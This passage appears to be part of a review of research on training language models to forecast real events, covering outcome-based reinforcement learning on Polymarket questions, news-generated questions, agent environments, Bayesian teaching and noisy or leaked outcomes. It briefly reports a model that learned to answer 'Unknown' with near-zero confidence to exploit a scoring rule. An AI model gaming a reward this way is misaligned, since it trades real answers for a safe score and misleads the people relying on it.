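In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and supplied headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes. The 1,265 test questions all had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

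The best training method improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 on the same questions, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. The researchers then added about 100,000 computer-generated questions to the training data and combined seven forecasts per question. This improved the score to 0.190, but they made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much the extra questions helped.

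Learning how often Polymarket questions resolve "yes" can explain at most half of the model's improvement. If its forecasts had been too high on average, lowering them all would have improved its Brier score. But its calibration error before training was 0.089, so its average forecast was off by at most 8.9 percentage points. Removing an error of that size would improve the score by 0.089², or about 0.008, which is half of the actual gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as more cautious forecasts or better use of the headlines.

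Standard GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, made the model badly overconfident because it divides the rewards for each question by how much they vary. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the 90% answer scores 0.19 higher, which is enough to make 90% the better answer on average. But the division makes the two gaps equal, so training favors 100% whenever the event happens, which is nine times out of ten. Training could therefore lead a model to treat a rule of thumb that is right 90% of the time as certain.

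Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of this model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the model's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it wrote that the probability was "almost zero" and then answered exactly zero.

*AlphaBet* reports a similar comparison on questions with several possible answers. Dividing the rewards made the model's probabilities worse but barely changed how often its top choice was right, so a test that counted only correct picks would not have shown the harm.

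### Questions written from news articles

Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions, and a model can get half of the yes-or-no ones right by guessing. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write questions from 248,321 news articles. A second model discarded invalid questions, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any that revealed the answer. The final set had 52,183 questions, about 7% of the candidates. Most of the answers are names or places. One question is who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025.

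The model gives one answer and its confidence, q. The researchers adapted the Brier score so that a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². On a hard question, a model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.01 by reporting 10% confidence, while any answer given with zero confidence earns zero. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%.

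In an experiment with 20,000 of these questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better). The test questions came from a newspaper not used for training. The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on the full set and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, on a separate test of 302 questions.

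Training only on the news questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added some of these to the final training set. *AlphaBet* applied the same method to another model, GLM-4.5-Air, whose score improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. The model also searched less than before, perhaps because it had learned from articles chosen for it.

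Questions written from news articles also leave out the base rate at which expected events fail to happen on time. The question about Ukraine assumes that parliament will confirm somebody by the deadline, because it was written from an article reporting that parliament did. A model trained on thousands of such questions can learn who tends to be appointed, but not how often appointments are delayed or abandoned. This gap could be serious, since FutureSearch found that Claude Opus 5's main advantage was its skepticism that events would happen by a deadline.

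### Training agents to search and forecast

*Forecast-Dojo*, published in September 2026, lets agents practice searching as well as forecasting. It replays resolved Polymarket events, using 1,338 for training and 230 for testing, and provides an archive of 18.8 million news articles. The agent forecasts each event on several dates, and each time it can read only articles published by that date.

The instructions include the heading "Set the outside view first" and tell the agent to move away from the base rate "only as far as the evidence justifies". They also give a formula for turning a count of past events into a probability. If an event has happened k times in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next t years is 1 − e^(−kt/n). For example, three events in ten years would imply a 26% chance over the next year.

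*Forecast-Dojo* trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to imitate the searches and reasoning of a 235-billion-parameter version, with no reward based on outcomes. The smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, on the scale from 0 to 2. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model did worse than that before training and only slightly better afterward. On yes-or-no questions alone, the trained model scored 0.539, which is worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

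The model received the outside-view instruction both before and after training, so the experiment can't show how much the instruction helped. But the score before training shows that the instruction alone was far from enough for this model.

*AlphaBet* uses the same environment but rewards each forecast according to the outcome. It trains GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events with a total of 3,965 forecasts. The table compares the main results. Lower scores are better, but the first row can't be compared with the others because it uses the ordinary yes-or-no scale.

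| Training | Before | After | Equal probability for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, outcome rewards | 0.215 | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| *Forecast-Dojo*, imitation | 0.924 | 0.749 | 0.771 |
| *AlphaBet*, outcome rewards | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |
| Chandak and colleagues' method, tested in *AlphaBet* | 0.731 | 0.765 | 0.771 |

Forecasting each event on several dates seems to have helped. A model that trained on the same events but forecast each only once scored 0.668 instead of 0.626. The difference was largest more than two weeks before the end of an event (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). A forecaster has less news early in an event, so a good starting estimate matters more. The model may therefore have learned better starting estimates from the extra dates, though it also had almost four times as many different forecasts to learn from.

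Other recent projects also report gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, it searched less, and it forecast better than Claude Opus 4.5. But its score was 0.254, which on the ordinary yes-or-no scale is no better than always saying 50%.

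*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on events that are still undecided. The system stores each forecast, waits for the outcome and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive days of training. Using undecided events rules out leaked answers, but each reward comes only after the outcome is known, which favors questions that resolve quickly.

### Did the models rely less on rules of thumb?

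These studies measured accuracy, calibration and sometimes how much the models searched, but not whether models relied less on rules of thumb after training. The closest thing to a test of that is an experiment in *AlphaBet* that separates finding evidence from using it. The researchers saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set without searching.

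| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| After training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The two versions scored 0.702 and 0.628 when each used its own articles, a difference of 0.074. The difference was still 0.060 when both read the same older articles. So about four-fifths of the improvement came from making better forecasts with the same evidence, and the rest from finding better articles.

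The column without articles is more relevant to sayings, because a model with nothing to read has to rely on what it learned in training. Here the untrained version scored worse than a forecaster who gave every option the same probability, and the trained version scored about the same as that forecaster. The trained version may have dropped some misleading rules, but it could also have become less confident when it knew little. A model could improve this much while still picking its favorites by the same sayings, as long as it gave them lower probabilities.

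Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts for consistency with one another as well as for accuracy. Their detailed results show that inconsistencies fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another after training, although their summary gives larger figures. But the probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, became less consistent even though the model's forecasting improved overall.

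Researchers could test this directly with little effort by measuring how much the invented precedent about candidates born in March shifts a model's forecasts before and after training on real outcomes.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Bayesian teaching gives the model a better training signal than a single outcome. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a simulated traveler who had hidden preferences, such as for price and number of stops. In each of several rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which the traveler preferred. Ordinary language models improved little after the first round because they made poor use of the later choices.

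The researchers also built a program that updated its beliefs about the traveler with Bayes' rule, and trained language models to imitate its recommendations. These models learned more from each new choice. They also did better than models trained to give the correct answer every time, even though the Bayesian program was often wrong in the early rounds, when it had little evidence.

The warning-sign example shows why imitating a Bayesian program can help, even if the program is sometimes wrong. The event followed in 12 of the 36 cases with the sign, so a model trained on outcomes gets 12 cases marked "yes" and 24 marked "no", and has to infer the 33% forecast from them. The Bayesian program would answer 33% in all 36 cases.

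The improvement transferred from flights to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which the models hadn't trained on. This suggests that they learned something general about updating on evidence. But all of these tasks involve learning a person's preferences from their choices, so they don't show that a model would find the right base rate for an election or a strike. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios for most real events, so nobody can calculate the ideal Bayesian forecast for a model to learn from. Developers would need to train on simulations and hope that the skill carries over.

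### Noisy outcomes, leaked answers and too few events

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several obstacles to training on outcomes at a larger scale. One is that a single outcome is weak evidence of the event's probability. If an event has a 30% chance, the root-mean-square difference between its outcome (0 or 1) and 0.3 is 46 percentage points. Averaging the outcomes of similar events reduces this error, but slowly. If a market always overestimates the chance of such events by 10 points, its price is still a better estimate of the true chance than the average outcome until there are about 21 events.

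Lee and colleagues therefore suggest training on market prices when similar events are rare and on outcomes when they are common. They also describe an earlier compromise, which accepts any forecast that matches the market price or is up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count as correct. However, a model trained on prices also learns the traders' mistakes, including any rule of thumb they believe.

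Leaked answers are another obstacle. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish between answers that leak through the material a model reads and answers it learned in pretraining. Chandak and colleagues found the first kind in the text of over 40% of the questions they had selected, and training on uncleaned questions made the model's forecasts worse. A model rewarded for finding the answer in the text may learn to trust whatever it reads, which would make rumors and misleading headlines more harmful.

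Pretraining also rules out most of history as training material, because a model that has already learned an event's outcome can give the answer without searching or reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest using past events that models recall poorly and inventing alternative versions of events, so that memory doesn't help.

Finally, many questions can depend on the same few events. The 3,965 forecasts in *AlphaBet* had only 1,028 outcomes, and one election or market rally can decide several outcomes at once. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic questions from a boom may do badly in a recession. It may also learn the rule of thumb that momentum continues, since that rule would have worked well during the boom.

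Rare events make it especially hard to tell a real cause from a spurious precedent. A pundit with 1,000 irrelevant facts had about a 62% chance of finding one that matched all ten past contests. Training on those outcomes would reward a model as much for using that fact as for using a real cause. Hundreds more questions about the same ten contests wouldn't help, because the fact would match those too.

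### Changing the commentary in the training text

Since some biases seem to depend on pretraining, developers could also remove commentary from the pretraining text or give it less weight. No published study appears to have tested whether this makes a model rely less on sayings or forecast better.

Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 matches in which a team led 2-0, and the leading team won 900 of them. If writers mention each lost lead ten times and each win once, the corpus has 1,000 mentions of lost leads and 900 of wins. A model that learned the frequency by counting mentions would estimate the chance of winning at 47%. Giving each match the same total weight would correct the estimate to 90%.

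Reweighting of this kind seems more promising than removing commentary, because columns and previews also report injuries, polls and the state of negotiations, and some of their sayings are accurate. Reliably filtering out only the false sayings would require first counting how often each one holds.

Reweighting the pretraining text would have no effect if the model already took its frequencies from match results. Researchers could test this by adding a third copy of the model to the experiment with an invented football league and training it on the same columns at reduced weight. They would need to compare the copies again after outcome training, because that training might remove any difference between them and make the more expensive change to the pretraining text unnecessary.
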